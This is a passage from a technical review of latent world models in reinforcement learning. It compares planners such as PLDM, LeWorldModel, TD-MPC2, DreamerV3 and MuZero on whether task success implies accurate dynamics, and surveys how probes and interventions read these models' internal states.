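Sobal and colleagues tested how well such planning works with different data and tasks. They compared PLDM with five model-free methods that also learn from reward-free recordings. In one task, a dot must pass through a door to reach a goal in another room. PLDM succeeded 80% of the time when trained on 3 million steps of good data, while the other methods succeeded 86% to 100% of the time. PLDM did best when only a few thousand steps were available, succeeding almost 50% of the time.

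The planner's main advantage was in handling new situations. After training on as few as five maze layouts, PLDM was the only method that reliably solved new ones. It could also avoid a pursuer without further training, because Sobal and colleagues could reverse the sign of the planning cost so that the agent maximised its distance from the pursuer. Most of the other methods can only move towards a goal.

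This flexibility takes computing time. Evaluating PLDM took about 100 times as long as evaluating the model-free methods, although LeWorldModel plans faster than DINO-WM.

### Objections to learning without rewards

A goal image doesn't show which of its details matter. Suppose the lamp beside the four-cell grid has a switch, and each code in the earlier square gets an extra coordinate of +1 or −1 for the lamp's state. The goal image shows the agent in G with the lamp on. The agent is in A with the lamp off and has one action left. Moving to G would leave a squared distance of 4 because the lamp would still be off, while switching on the lamp would leave a squared distance of 2 because the agent would still be in A. The agent therefore switches on the lamp, even if the user cares only about reaching G.

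A user can choose another cost function without retraining the model, as Sobal and colleagues did, but this works only if the encoder has kept the relevant information. In the cube task, Maes and colleagues trained nonlinear probes to recover the angle of the robot's gripper from each model's codes. The correlation with the true angle was 0.92 for DINO-WM but only 0.21 for LeWorldModel. The information was present in the images, but LeWorldModel mostly lost it, so a new cost function that depended on the angle would be of little use.

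Adding a reconstruction loss lowered LeWorldModel's success rate on Push-T from 96% to 86%, perhaps because the encoder then stored visual details that don't help with control.

Whether a JEPA ignores unpredictable details also depends on the regulariser. If a lamp blinks at random and one coordinate records it as +1 or −1, the best prediction is 0 and the squared error is always 1. Leaving the lamp out removes this error, but a Gaussian regulariser requires the coordinate to vary, so the coordinate has to encode something else. A simple scene may not have enough other predictable features. Maes and colleagues suggest that this is why their model did worse in the two rooms, where the dot's position has only two dimensions and the code has 192. But probes recovered the position from their model's code as accurately as from PLDM's, so the problem may be in the transition model or the planner.

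Latent distance can also be a poor guide to progress. If a wall separates A from G on the grid, an agent in A must go through C and B. In the earlier codes, A is at a squared distance of 2 from G, and C is at 4. An agent that looks only one step ahead therefore stays in A, because C appears further from G. It needs to look three steps ahead to see that the detour reaches G. However, errors accumulate over long rollouts, and Maes and colleagues acknowledge that their planning is limited to short horizons. HILP, one of the model-free methods in Sobal and colleagues' comparison, addresses the problem by learning codes whose distances are proportional to the number of steps between states.

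HILP was also less affected by gaps in the data. When Sobal and colleagues removed every recording in which the dot passed through the door, PLDM's success fell from 80% to 34%, while HILP still reached every goal. The other four methods fell to between 8% and 26%. PLDM needs recordings that cover the important transitions, but the actions in them don't have to be good ones. It learned from random movements and short episodes better than those four methods, because even a poorly chosen action shows what that action does.

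Maes and colleagues propose training on large and varied video collections to reduce the need for data from each environment. V-JEPA 2, by Assran and colleagues, shows that this can work for a robot arm. Internet video does not record the robot's actions, however, so the robot data still have to cover the effects of those actions. Assran and colleagues limited each planned movement to about 13 cm because larger movements were rare in the robot data.

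## Does success at a task show that the model is accurate?

Researchers usually judge a world model by how well its agent performs, which works only if an agent with a wrong model would perform badly. Some argue that it would, because good control requires correct predictions wherever the task depends on them. Others argue that the policy and value networks can choose good actions even when the transition model is wrong, in which case a high score would not show that a person can trust the agent's rollouts.

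### The case that good control requires an accurate model

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider note that Richens, Everitt and Abel have formalised the claim that any sufficiently general goal-directed agent must learn a world model, at least implicitly. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for agents that learn Q-values for several goals.

The four-cell grid shows why the number of goals matters. Suppose the agent can leave every cell, and each cell's value is 0.9 raised to the power of its distance from the goal.

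| Goal | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Value of G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1 |
| A | 1 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Q-values learned only for the goal at G cannot rule out the earlier swapped model, in which moving north from C leads to B. Q-values for the goal at A do rule it out, because A has a value of 1 and B only 0.81. In a finite deterministic environment, the Q-values determine every transition if each state has a different list of values across the goals. If transitions are random, this guarantee requires at least as many goals as states.

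Letcher and colleagues recover the implied transitions with P-learning. It holds the Q-values fixed and adjusts a candidate transition model until the Bellman equation holds, whereas Q-learning adjusts the Q-values to fit the environment. In a grid with four rooms, one goal was enough for almost perfect recovery when moves were deterministic. A windy version needed four goals, and a version with random teleporting needed 20. In Reacher, the model recovered from agents trained on four position goals was accurate enough to train near-optimal policies for reaching particular velocities. The rank correlation between an agent's performance and the accuracy of its implied model was 0.98.

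This is strong evidence that capable agents can contain accurate information about their environment. But P-learning extracts that information from the Q-values, not from the explicit transition model that a latent world model uses to produce rollouts. An agent's Q-values could imply the right dynamics while its transition model predicts something else.

### Faithful world models

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider test the transition model directly. They call a latent world model faithful if it is action-equivariant and its encoder is injective, meaning no two environment states share a latent state. The code that recorded only the agent's column on the grid was action-equivariant but not injective. An MDP homomorphism that merges A and B isn't injective either. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider require injectivity because they want a model that works for any task.

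They measure action-equivariance with latent rollout consistency (LRC). The model encodes the start of a recorded episode and predicts H steps ahead using the recorded actions. Let ẑ be the predicted latent state, z the encoding of what really happened, and z̄ the average of z over all test episodes. Then:

LRC(H) = 1 − Σ (z − ẑ)² / Σ (z − z̄)²

Both sums run over the test episodes and the coordinates of the latent state. If the true codes in two episodes are 1 and −1 and the model predicts 0.5 and −0.5, LRC is 1 − 0.5/2 = 75%. A perfect model scores 100%, a model that always predicts the average scores 0%, and a model with a larger squared error than that scores below 0%.

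A code that omits most of the state can be easy to predict and still get a high LRC, so Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also train probes to recover positions and velocities from the latent state. Successful probes suggest that the encoder is injective but don't prove it.

To see how these measures relate to reward, they gave a planner the true simulator for a version of CartPole in which the agent must first swing the pole upright, then corrupted one part at a time. Adding noise to the transitions lowered both LRC and reward, although a nonlinear probe could still recover the state perfectly. This result supports the first side of the dispute, at least for an agent that relies entirely on its model. When they kept the transitions exact and added noise to the encoder, LRC fell sharply but reward could stay high. A low LRC doesn't show whether the fault is in the transitions or the encoder, or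 whether it affects control.

### High reward with inaccurate rollouts

The main experiments cover DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel on CartPole, Reacher and Pendulum, where the agent swings up a single pole. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained each model from pixels and from state variables, which include the velocities, with four random seeds per condition. They measured LRC on 1,000 episodes of random actions per environment. The table shows the results on CartPole, with LRC at 10 steps.

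| Model | LRC from states | LRC from pixels | Reward from states | Solves the task from pixels? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 95.2% | 63.8% | 871 | Yes |
| TD-MPC2 | 97.4% | 29.6% | 878 | Yes |
| LeWorldModel | 100.0% | 96.7% | 757 | No (reward 151) |

TD-MPC2 controls the pole well from pixels even though its rollouts soon lose most of their accuracy. LeWorldModel predicts its own codes much better but fails the task. Ranking the pixel models by reward would therefore put LeWorldModel last, even though its rollouts are the most consistent.

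Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest two reasons why TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 succeed anyway. Training on reward may let them learn shortcuts that work only for the task, or the policy and value networks may contain information that the transition model lacks. The results of Letcher and colleagues fit the second explanation. TD-MPC2 also plans over a short horizon and adds the value of the last latent state, so it doesn't need an accurate 10-step rollout. LeWorldModel has no policy or value network to compensate for its errors, and swinging up the pole takes longer than the 30 steps over which its rollouts were measured.

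Low reward can also result from the way the planner scores its plans. Vesessook and Yang, in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, study planners that optimise a long plan but carry out only the beginning before planning again. Suppose an agent one move from its goal plans five steps and scores only the final position. Waiting for four steps and then moving scores as well as moving at once, so an agent that carries out one step per plan might wait forever. Vesessook and Yang repaired LeWorldModel-style agents on two tasks by scoring the position at the end of the part carried out. This flaw is unlikely to explain the CartPole result, because Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider scored every predicted step.

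The test data favour LeWorldModel in one respect, because half its training episodes came from the same random procedure as the test episodes, while the other two models learned from their own experience. Some of TD-MPC2's errors may therefore occur in situations that its policy avoids. However, the versions trained from states scored above 95% on the same test, so the difference in training data can't explain the whole gap between training from pixels and training from states.

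Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider conclude that none of the models solves its task by faithfully modelling the environment. The state-based version of LeWorldModel that they built fits this conclusion poorly, because it solves CartPole with an LRC of 99.9% at 30 steps, and probes recover the velocities with an error of less than 1%. The conclusion is better supported for models that learn from pixels. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also describe their results as counterexamples to the assumption that good control implies an accurate model, and three simple deterministic tasks can support that claim.

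### Missing velocities and nonlinear observations

Pixels are difficult partly because one image doesn't show how fast things are moving. Across the three tasks, probes recovered positions with errors of mostly 0–7% and velocities with errors of 3–22%, where 100% is the error of a control probe trained on shuffled targets. On CartPole, predictions were worst when the cart or pole was moving fast.

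To test whether missing velocities cause the inaccurate rollouts, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained new CartPole models that received the true velocities along with the pixels. During a test rollout, the models received them only at the start.

| Pixel model | 10-step LRC | With true velocities |
|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2, three frames | 29.6% | 80.8% |
| TD-MPC2, one frame | 27.7% | 79.5% |
| LeWorldModel, three frames | 96.7% | 99.6% |
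| LeWorldModel, one frame | 79.4% | 99.3% |
| DreamerV3 | 63.8% | 37.9% |

The velocities greatly improved TD-MPC2's rollouts but hardly changed its reward. LeWorldModel's reward with three frames rose only from 151 to 178, far below the 757 it achieved from states. DreamerV3 did worse in both rollouts and reward, perhaps because only its posterior received the velocities, while its rollouts use the prior.

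The one-frame LeWorldModel also shows why LRC needs a second test. Its velocity error was 130%, worse than the control, yet its LRC was 79%. The model predicted its own codes fairly well even though the codes contained almost no usable information about velocity.

In a further experiment, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider passed CartPole's five state variables through up to three layers of nonlinear functions before giving them to the encoder. The functions are invertible, so no information is lost, but they can make the motion look more complicated. For example, they shrink negative numbers to a fifth of their size, so a cart moving left at a steady speed of 1 would seem to slow to 0.2 as it passed zero.

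LeWorldModel's LRC and reward both fell as the number of layers grew, and it solved the task only with no layers or one. The error in decoding positions was about 0.5% with one layer and more than 1.5% with two. An encoder therefore needs to keep the right information and produce codes whose changes the transition model can learn.

### When reward predictions hide the error

Developers often choose between models by their prediction error on held-out data, assuming that lower error leads to better control. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) challenges that assumption. Whether lower error leads to better control depends largely on which predictions the developer checks.

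*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) compares errors in reward with errors in physical quantities that matter to the task, such as a robot's speed. Vakalis uses linear probes to read these quantities from the latent state that the model predicts, then compares them with their values in the environment under the same actions. The resulting score is called the operator error.

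The first test used the five published sizes of multi-task TD-MPC2 on Cheetah, a simulated running robot. Models with higher operator error tended to have lower return, with a rank correlation of −0.90. The error in predicted reward was between 0.03 and 0.09 for all five. The largest model, with 317 million parameters, was among the best at predicting reward, but it had the highest operator error and its return collapsed.

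With five models, a rank correlation of −0.90 means that the order by error is the reverse of the order by return, except that two neighbours are swapped. If the orders were unrelated, a correlation at least this negative would occur about 4% of the time. The models also share a training recipe, so they are not independent samples. The result gives limited support to the first side of the dispute, since the more accurate models generally controlled the robot better. It also shows that a small reward error doesn't guarantee accurate dynamics.

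Vakalis then ranked the models by their Bellman residual, which measures how far their values are from satisfying the Bellman equation. This ranking agreed only weakly with the ranking by operator error (a correlation of 0.30). When Vakalis restricted operator error to the directions that affect value, the two rankings agreed perfectly. Measures based on value therefore missed errors in the rest of the dynamics.

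Training on rewards didn't ensure accurate dynamics either. Three LeWorldModel runs trained without rewards had an average operator error of 0.38 on Cheetah, compared with 0.84 for a TD-MPC2 model trained on that task. The gap remained with nonlinear probes and when Vakalis used only quantities that both models represented well. But the two models received different kinds of input, and the comparison includes only one TD-MPC2 run of each type.

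### Testing the effect of each action

A high operator error can mean that the encoder lost a quantity or that the transition model changed it wrongly. To separate these causes, Vakalis uses a finer test with three stages, called gates:

1. A probe must be able to read the quantity from the encodings of real observations.
2. The experimenter changes the agent's actions in the real environment. The same probe must be able to detect the effect of this change in the encodings of the real outcomes.
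3. The experimenter makes the same change in the model's rollout and compares the predicted effect with the real one.

If a model fails either of the first two gates, the test doesn't show whether its transition model is accurate. If it passes both but does poorly at the third, it represents the quantity but mispredicts how actions affect it.

Vakalis applied the test to Cheetah's speed after five steps, using 96 groups of test situations, each with three starting points and six changes to the motor commands. The models were LeWorldModel and PreJEPA, which predicts features from a fixed DINOv2 encoder. Vakalis also applied the test to a second task, Finger Spin, where the measured quantity was how fast a robot finger spins an object. The table gives R² at each gate. A score of 1 is perfect, and a negative score at the third gate means the predictions were worse than assuming that changing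 the motor commands has no effect.

| Task and model | Current quantity | Real effect | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, LeWorldModel (3 checkpoints) | 0.58 to 0.61 | 0.13 to 0.20 | −6.33 to −3.36 |
| Cheetah, PreJEPA (5 seeds) | Passed | About 0.39 | −0.005 to 0.064 |
| Finger Spin, LeWorldModel (3 seeds) | 0.54 to 0.56 | 0.73 to 0.79 | −0.87, 0.29 and 0.37 |

On Cheetah, LeWorldModel's predicted effects had a squared error about four to seven times that of the no-effect baseline. The predicted change in the features as a whole was in roughly the right direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.89, but the part relevant to speed was almost unrelated to the real effect and about twice as large. For example, if the real change is (10, 1) and the model predicts (10, −2), the cosine similarity is 0.96, even though the second number has the wrong sign and is twice as large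 as it should be. LRC could also miss such an error, because it mostly reflects the coordinates that vary most.

The other results are less severe. PreJEPA predicted almost no effect, and two of the three LeWorldModel runs on Finger Spin predicted part of the real effect. The probe detected real effects much better on Finger Spin than on Cheetah, where it explained at most 20% of their variation for LeWorldModel. So the most extreme failure comes from the test with the weakest measurements. But in every case that passed the first two gates, the probe was less accurate on the model's predictions than on the encodings of the real outcomes.

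LeWorldModel did better than TD-MPC2 on the coarse test but failed the fine one badly. This is possible because the coarse test measures errors in the predicted quantity, while the fine test measures errors in the difference an action makes. For example, if action 1 leads to a speed of 5.1 and action 2 to a speed of 4.9, a model that predicts 5.0 for both is off by only 0.1 each time but misses the difference between the actions.

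| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Error in each speed | Effect of choosing action 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 5.1 | 4.9 | – | +0.2 |
| Model X | 4.8 | 5.2 | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| Model Y | 4.6 | 4.4 | 0.5 | +0.2 |

Model X has smaller errors in speed, so it does better on the coarse test. But it gets the effect of the action backwards, so a planner using it to run fast would wrongly choose action 2. With Model Y, the planner would choose correctly.

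The fine test doesn't show that TD-MPC2 is the better of the two models. In an audit of three newly trained TD-MPC2 runs, every case failed one of the first two gates, so Vakalis could not judge their transition models.

In *Imagined Rollouts are Kinematic, Not Dynamic*, Schäfer, Moller and colleagues (2026) argue that world models tend to fail in a related way over long rollouts, by continuing the observed motion instead of predicting how forces change it. Their measure of how closely a rollout follows simple rules of motion stayed flat while the policy's reward collapsed. A rollout can therefore look smooth and physically plausible even when the model mispredicts the effects of the agent's actions.

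### Looking for warning signs inside the model

Vakalis also tested which parts of DreamerV3's latent state a probe could use to recover the current task quantities. Only the centred log-probabilities behind the posterior passed at all four checkpoints. The sampled code, the most likely code and the deterministic memory failed at every checkpoint, and even 1,024 samples did not recover what the log-probabilities contained. DreamerV3 continues its rollouts from a sampled code and the memory, so it doesn't directly use the log-probabilities on which the probe succeeded. The experiment did not test whether the rollouts were accurate.

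A common way to detect unreliable predictions is to train several models with different random seeds and measure how much they disagree. For the five PreJEPA models, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the actual error when the actions came from a trained policy, but only 0.03 when the actions were random. Disagreement therefore gave almost no indication of error in unfamiliar situations, where a user would most need a warning.

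Adding a measure of distance from the training data slightly improved the ranking of errors for PreJEPA. When Vakalis applied the same formula to other models, the ranking got slightly worse, with the correlation falling from 0.78 to 0.76 for TD-MPC2 and from 0.42 to 0.39 for LeWorldModel. Developers would therefore need to recheck such a correction for each type of model.

### How much MuZero depends on its model

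The MuZero experiments come closest to isolating what the transition model contributes. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, 30 on Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft must land safely, and 20 on Atari Breakout. They judged the model by the discounted rewards it predicted for a sequence of actions, which is much closer to MuZero's training objective than LRC is.

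Predictions a few steps ahead were very accurate for the agent's usual behaviour. Errors grew steadily as the horizon approached the 5 or 10 steps used in training, and were larger for action sequences the agent was unlikely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training were very inaccurate at evaluating the better policies the same agents learned later. Searching deeper with a model that undervalues a better policy won't help the agent find it.

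He and colleagues then tested planning with less help from the other networks. They replaced the value network's estimates with random rollouts inside the model, and compared searches with and without guidance from the policy network. Without that guidance, search with the learned model did much worse in Cart Pole than the same search with the true simulator, and it failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout.

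When the policy network guided the search, enough search improved on the policy network alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout. The policy network steers the search towards actions the agent often takes, and the model predicts the consequences of these actions best. MuZero can therefore plan well with a model that is inaccurate for other actions. Jinke He and colleagues speculate that the model may help mainly by giving the agent a more powerful representation of policies and values, much as MR.Q benefits from learning a model that it never uses for planning.

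This is the most direct evidence that other networks can make an agent succeed even when its model is wrong. But it probably makes the model look worse than it is, because the random rollouts ran for up to 16, 128 and 32 steps in the three tasks, well beyond the 5 or 10 steps used in training.

### Routes through an impossible city

The same dispute arises over sequence models, which predict the next item in a sequence and have no reward or explicit transition model. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions based on taxi rides in Manhattan. Each sequence began with an origin and a destination.

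A model trained on shortest routes met the usual standards for having learned the map. It found the true shortest path for 97% of new pairs of places, its next turn was almost always legal, and a probe could identify the current intersection from its internal state 91% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues argue that a test of only the next step is too easy to pass. In a version of Connect Four that ends only when all seven columns are full, with room for 1,000 discs in each, a program that ignores the board and drops each disc into a random column would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions. It could make an illegal move only after a column had filled up.

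They therefore test longer sequences in two ways. The compression test checks whether the model allows the same continuations after two routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination. On the four-cell grid, for example, going north and then east from C ends in the same cell as going east and then north. The distinction test uses routes that lead to different states and checks whether the model finds the continuations that are legal from one state but not the other.

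| Training routes | Legal next turns | Probe accuracy | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with varied distances | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from the random-walk model's routes contained streets with impossible orientations and roads that would have to pass over others. Adding random errors to true routes at the model's error rate produced a map much closer to the real one, so occasional random errors don't explain the result.

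The errors mattered once the task changed. When random detours replaced 1% of the turns, the share of the shortest-path model's routes that were valid fell from 99% to 69%. When they replaced 10% of the turns, fewer than 10% of its routes were valid. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 97% of the time when half the turns were detours. It probably recovered better because its training data covered many more ways of moving around the city. PLDM similarly benefited from recordings that covered the important transitions.

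Vafa and colleagues found similar failures in large language models on seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 on compression. These language models are now old, and none of the systems in the study chose actions to earn rewards, so the results apply to latent world models only by analogy. Still, the detour experiment shows that a system can succeed at a familiar task and fail at a closely related one.

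### The reply from value equivalence

A supporter of value equivalence can accept many of these findings without seeing a problem, because value equivalence does not aim for accuracy beyond the task. On this view, a low LRC may show only that the model left out details irrelevant to the task.

The reply is strongest against the requirement that a model lose no information about the state, which is stricter than most single tasks need. It is weaker against the errors that He and colleagues found in predicted returns, which a value-equivalent model should get right. It also doesn't explain why the largest TD-MPC2 model's return collapsed on Cheetah.

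Most of the evidence against relying on task success comes from simple simulated tasks, often with only three to five models per comparison. The studies by Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider and by Vakalis are recent preprints that other groups have had little time to repeat. The two studies show that an agent can perform well with inaccurate rollouts, but they don't show how often this happens in larger systems.

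### An experiment that could decide the matter

The CartPole experiment adds noise to the true simulator to test a planner that relies only on its model, while the MuZero experiments test search without guidance from other networks. Combining the two approaches in one trained agent would show how much its success depends on accurate transitions.

Experimenters could freeze an agent such as TD-MPC2 and replace only its transition model. One replacement would run the real simulator and encode the result, which gives the correct next latent state. Others would add increasingly large errors to the effects of actions, with the errors measured in situations the agent visits. For each replacement, they would record the return with the policy and value networks in place, and again with a planner that uses only predicted rewards.

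If good control requires an accurate model, return should fall as the model's errors grow, even with the other networks in place. If those networks compensate for the model's errors, return should stay high until the experimenters remove the networks, and giving the intact agent the correct transitions should raise its return only slightly.

DreamerV3 would need a different procedure because it doesn't plan when it acts. The experimenters would have to train a new policy inside each altered model and then test it in the real environment.

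The experiment should also vary the number of goals used in training. Letcher and colleagues' theory predicts that Q-values trained on more goals will determine the dynamics more completely. If the explicit transition model also improves as goals are added, success across many goals would be much better evidence of an accurate model than a high score on one goal.

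## Can a trained world model be read with probes and interventions?

Ordinary training can produce structure in the latent state that people can find afterwards, so developers may not need to design the state to be readable. Researchers look for this structure with probes and with interventions, which change the latent state to see what depends on it. These tools matter most for models without a decoder, such as JEPAs. *Probing the Latent World* (2026) describes the difficulty of interpreting a JEPA as a structural consequence of its design.

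### What a probe measures

To train a probe, the experimenter freezes the world model, encodes many observations, and fits a small model that predicts a quantity q from the latent state z. A linear probe learns only a list of weights w and a constant b:

q̂ = w · z + b

The usual score is R² on observations that the probe did not train on.

A nonlinear probe replaces the weighted sum with a small neural network. In the square of codes for the four-cell grid, a linear probe can read the agent's column, because the first coordinate is 0 in the west and √2 in the east. It cannot read whether the agent is on the diagonal (in C or G). The average code of C and G equals that of A and B, so no weighted sum separates the two pairs. A nonlinear probe can separate them by checking whether the two coordinates are equal.

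A flexible probe finds more, but it may compute the quantity itself instead of finding it in the latent state. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) tested V-JEPA 2 with three probes on IntPhys2, a set of physically possible and impossible videos. The linear probe scored 41%, a small neural network scored 57%, and a probe that can weigh different moments of the video scored 78%. All the scores are multiples of 1/51, so the test set was probably small.

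A probe's score means little without a baseline. *Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes* (2022) tested whether agents remembered where the walls were. Always giving the same answer would be correct about 81% of the time in small mazes and 78% in large ones. In the large mazes, models with memory did only slightly better than a model without it.

Experimenters also run the same probe on the raw input and on an untrained network, because a quantity may be easy to read before the model has learned anything. Modgil (2026), in *Readable Is Not Steerable*, studied models of simulated fluid flow and found that one direction in an untrained network's latent space had a correlation of 0.95 with the flow's energy. The energy is half the average squared velocity, and the velocities were the input. Hewitt and Liang introduced another check, in which the probe is trained on arbitrary labels. A probe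 that also learns these labels well is probably memorising.

### Why interventions are needed

A probe can decode information that the model never uses. Suppose the transition model for the four-cell grid gets the agent's column from the first coordinate of the code, which is slightly noisy, and a third coordinate records the column exactly but has no effect on the predictions. A probe for the column would rely mainly on the third coordinate, so it would be very accurate but give no information about how the model predicts.

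An intervention tests for this by shifting the latent state along the probe's direction:

z′ = z + αw/‖w‖

Here α sets the size of the shift. In the original two-coordinate code, adding (√2, 0) to C's code should make the model predict as if the agent were in the east column, so moving north should lead to G instead of A. Shifting the unused third coordinate would leave the prediction at A.

Modgil found an example of this in exploratory work. One direction in the latent space gave an almost perfect reading of the flow's spectral shape, or how its energy is spread over large and small swirls. But moving the latent state along that direction did not change the decoded flow.

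An intervention is convincing if it produces the specific change that the probe's label predicts and a random shift of the same size does not. Experimenters can also use amnesic probing, in which they remove the probed property from the latent state and measure whether the model's behaviour gets worse.

Studies of two board games helped establish these methods. In 2022, McGrath and colleagues used probes to track how AlphaZero came to represent human chess concepts, such as material balance, during training. In 2023, Li and colleagues studied Othello-GPT, a transformer trained to predict the next move in Othello from earlier moves. Nonlinear probes could read the contents of each square from the model's activations. When the researchers altered the activations to change a disc, the model predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. Linear probes did poorly in that study, but Nanda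 and colleagues later found that they worked well if the labels were "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". A probe can therefore fail because the experimenter described the quantity in the wrong terms.

### Ball positions in IRIS and DIAMOND

Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, applied probes and interventions to the world models of IRIS and DIAMOND on the Atari games Breakout and Pong. Zhang took the true positions and scores from the game's memory and trained linear and nonlinear probes on 10,000 frames per game. The table shows the best R² across layers for Breakout.

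| | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Untrained model | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| IRIS, linear probe | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, nonlinear probe | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, linear probe | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, nonlinear probe | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

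The results for the paddle and the score are uninformative, because a linear probe can read both directly from the pixels. The ball is a better test, and both models clearly make its position easier to read than it is from the pixels. The estimates of its vertical position are still imprecise. With an R² of 0.58, the typical error is about 65% as large as the ball's typical variation. In Pong, which has a simpler screen, linear probes read the ball's position with an R² of at least 0.95.

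Zhang's untrained model is a weaker control than it looks, because the probes on it may have fitted badly. The paddle probe's R² of −1.14 is far worse than guessing the average, although the model's input pixels contain the paddle's position almost perfectly. In Modgil's untrained network, by contrast, many properties of the input remained readable.

Probes can read the ball's horizontal position from IRIS's image encoder, before the model predicts anything, with an R² of 0.83. The transformer that predicts the next frame raises this by only 0.02. Zhang suggests that the encoder handles where things are while the transformer handles how they change. The probes used single frames, so they could not test the claim about the transformer.

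In DIAMOND, the ball is easiest to read with a linear probe at the bottleneck, the narrowest part of the network. In one later layer, a linear probe's R² falls to −0.27 while a nonlinear probe's is still 0.91, so the layer still encodes the ball, but in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract.

To intervene, Zhang shifted the activations in a middle layer of IRIS along each probe's direction and used the KL divergence to measure the change in the predicted tokens for the next frame. Larger shifts produced larger changes, with correlations of about 0.97 for the ball and the paddle. Zhang concludes that the model uses these representations.

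This evidence is weaker than the correlation suggests. For small shifts in any direction that affects the output, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the shift. Evenly spaced numbers starting at zero have a correlation of about 0.97 with their squares, so a direction unrelated to the ball could give the same result. Zhang reports no comparison with random directions and did not check whether the predicted ball moved the right way. But shifts along the paddle's direction changed the predictions about 16 times as much as equal shifts along the ball's, so the model is more sensitive to some directions than others.

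Zhang also examined IRIS's 40 attention heads, the parts of the transformer that determine how much each earlier token contributes to a prediction. The four most selective heads concentrated on different regions of the screen. When Zhang replaced single tokens, the one covering the score and some of the bricks had the largest effect, changing about half of the predicted tokens. In Breakout, the effect of replacing a token correlated moderately with its distance from the ball (0.56), but in Pong the correlation was 0.13. None of these tests measured the agent's actions, so they don't show how much of its play the located variables explain.

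### Memory circuits in DreamerV3

In *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3*, Sobotka (2025) looked for circuits, which are small subnetworks that perform a particular function. DreamerV3 stores what it must remember in sparse representations, and Sobotka used an optimisation method to find the parameters the agent needs to store that information and act on it. A circuit with as little as 0.16% of the original parameters retained full performance on the task. Sobotka then used gradients to edit the circuits and change the agent's behaviour, which succeeded 90% of the time on average.

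The successful edits are good evidence that the circuits control what the agent does, but even a small circuit can be hard to understand. In a network with 10 million parameters, 0.16% would be 16,000 parameters, too many for a person to interpret one by one.

A circuit that matches the full network's performance also may not work the same way. Sobotka took agents from earlier in training, switched off every parameter outside the circuits, and found that this could improve them. Selecting which parameters to remove can therefore add skill, so some of a circuit's performance may come from the selection rather than the original network. The experiments concern memory and behaviour, and do not establish whether DreamerV3's rollouts are correct.

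### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

The most detailed results come from DRC, a recurrent network trained to play Sokoban with model-free reinforcement learning. It has no explicit transition model. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. DRC's hidden state has the same layout as the grid, with 32 numbers for each square in each of three layers. The network updates every layer three times before each move.

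Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, guessed that such an agent would plan using two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next enter it, and the direction in which a box will next leave it. Either value can also be "never". They trained a linear probe with only 160 parameters to read each fact from the 32 numbers at that square. The probes did far better than equivalent probes on the raw game screen. Together, their readings usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

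Bush and colleagues then gave the agent extra time by making it stand still for five steps. The plans decoded with the probes became more accurate with each update, as one would expect if the agent were searching for a solution.

To test whether the plans affect behaviour, they built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally takes the short route. They added the probe's "never" direction to the hidden state at each square on the short route, and the direction of the desired move at the start of the long route. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route.

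| Layer changed | Walking, probe | Walking, random | Pushing, probe | Pushing, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

Random shifts of similar size succeeded surprisingly often, which is why this control matters. The probe's directions still did much better in every layer.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that the network's plans predict its actions about 50 steps ahead. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, later explained how the network builds a plan. They inspected all 96 channels of the hidden state, each a grid with one number per square of the board, and found that 59 store routes directly. For example, a high value in a "box moves right" channel means that the agent will push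 a box right from that square.

Suppose a box is in square 1 of a row and its target is in square 5, so the agent must push the box right from squares 1, 2, 3 and 4. The network first activates the channel at square 1, near the box, and at square 4, near the target. Kernels, small grids of weights that the network applies at every square, then extend the route forwards to square 2 and backwards to square 3. If a wall blocks the route, the network puts a negative value there. The same kernels carry that value back along the route, which removes the route and allows another to take over. When two routes compete, connections between the channels strengthen the more active one and suppress the other.

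The kernels encode where each move leads, so they contain part of a transition model even though the agent trained without one. This fits the theoretical claim that capable agents learn a model at least implicitly.

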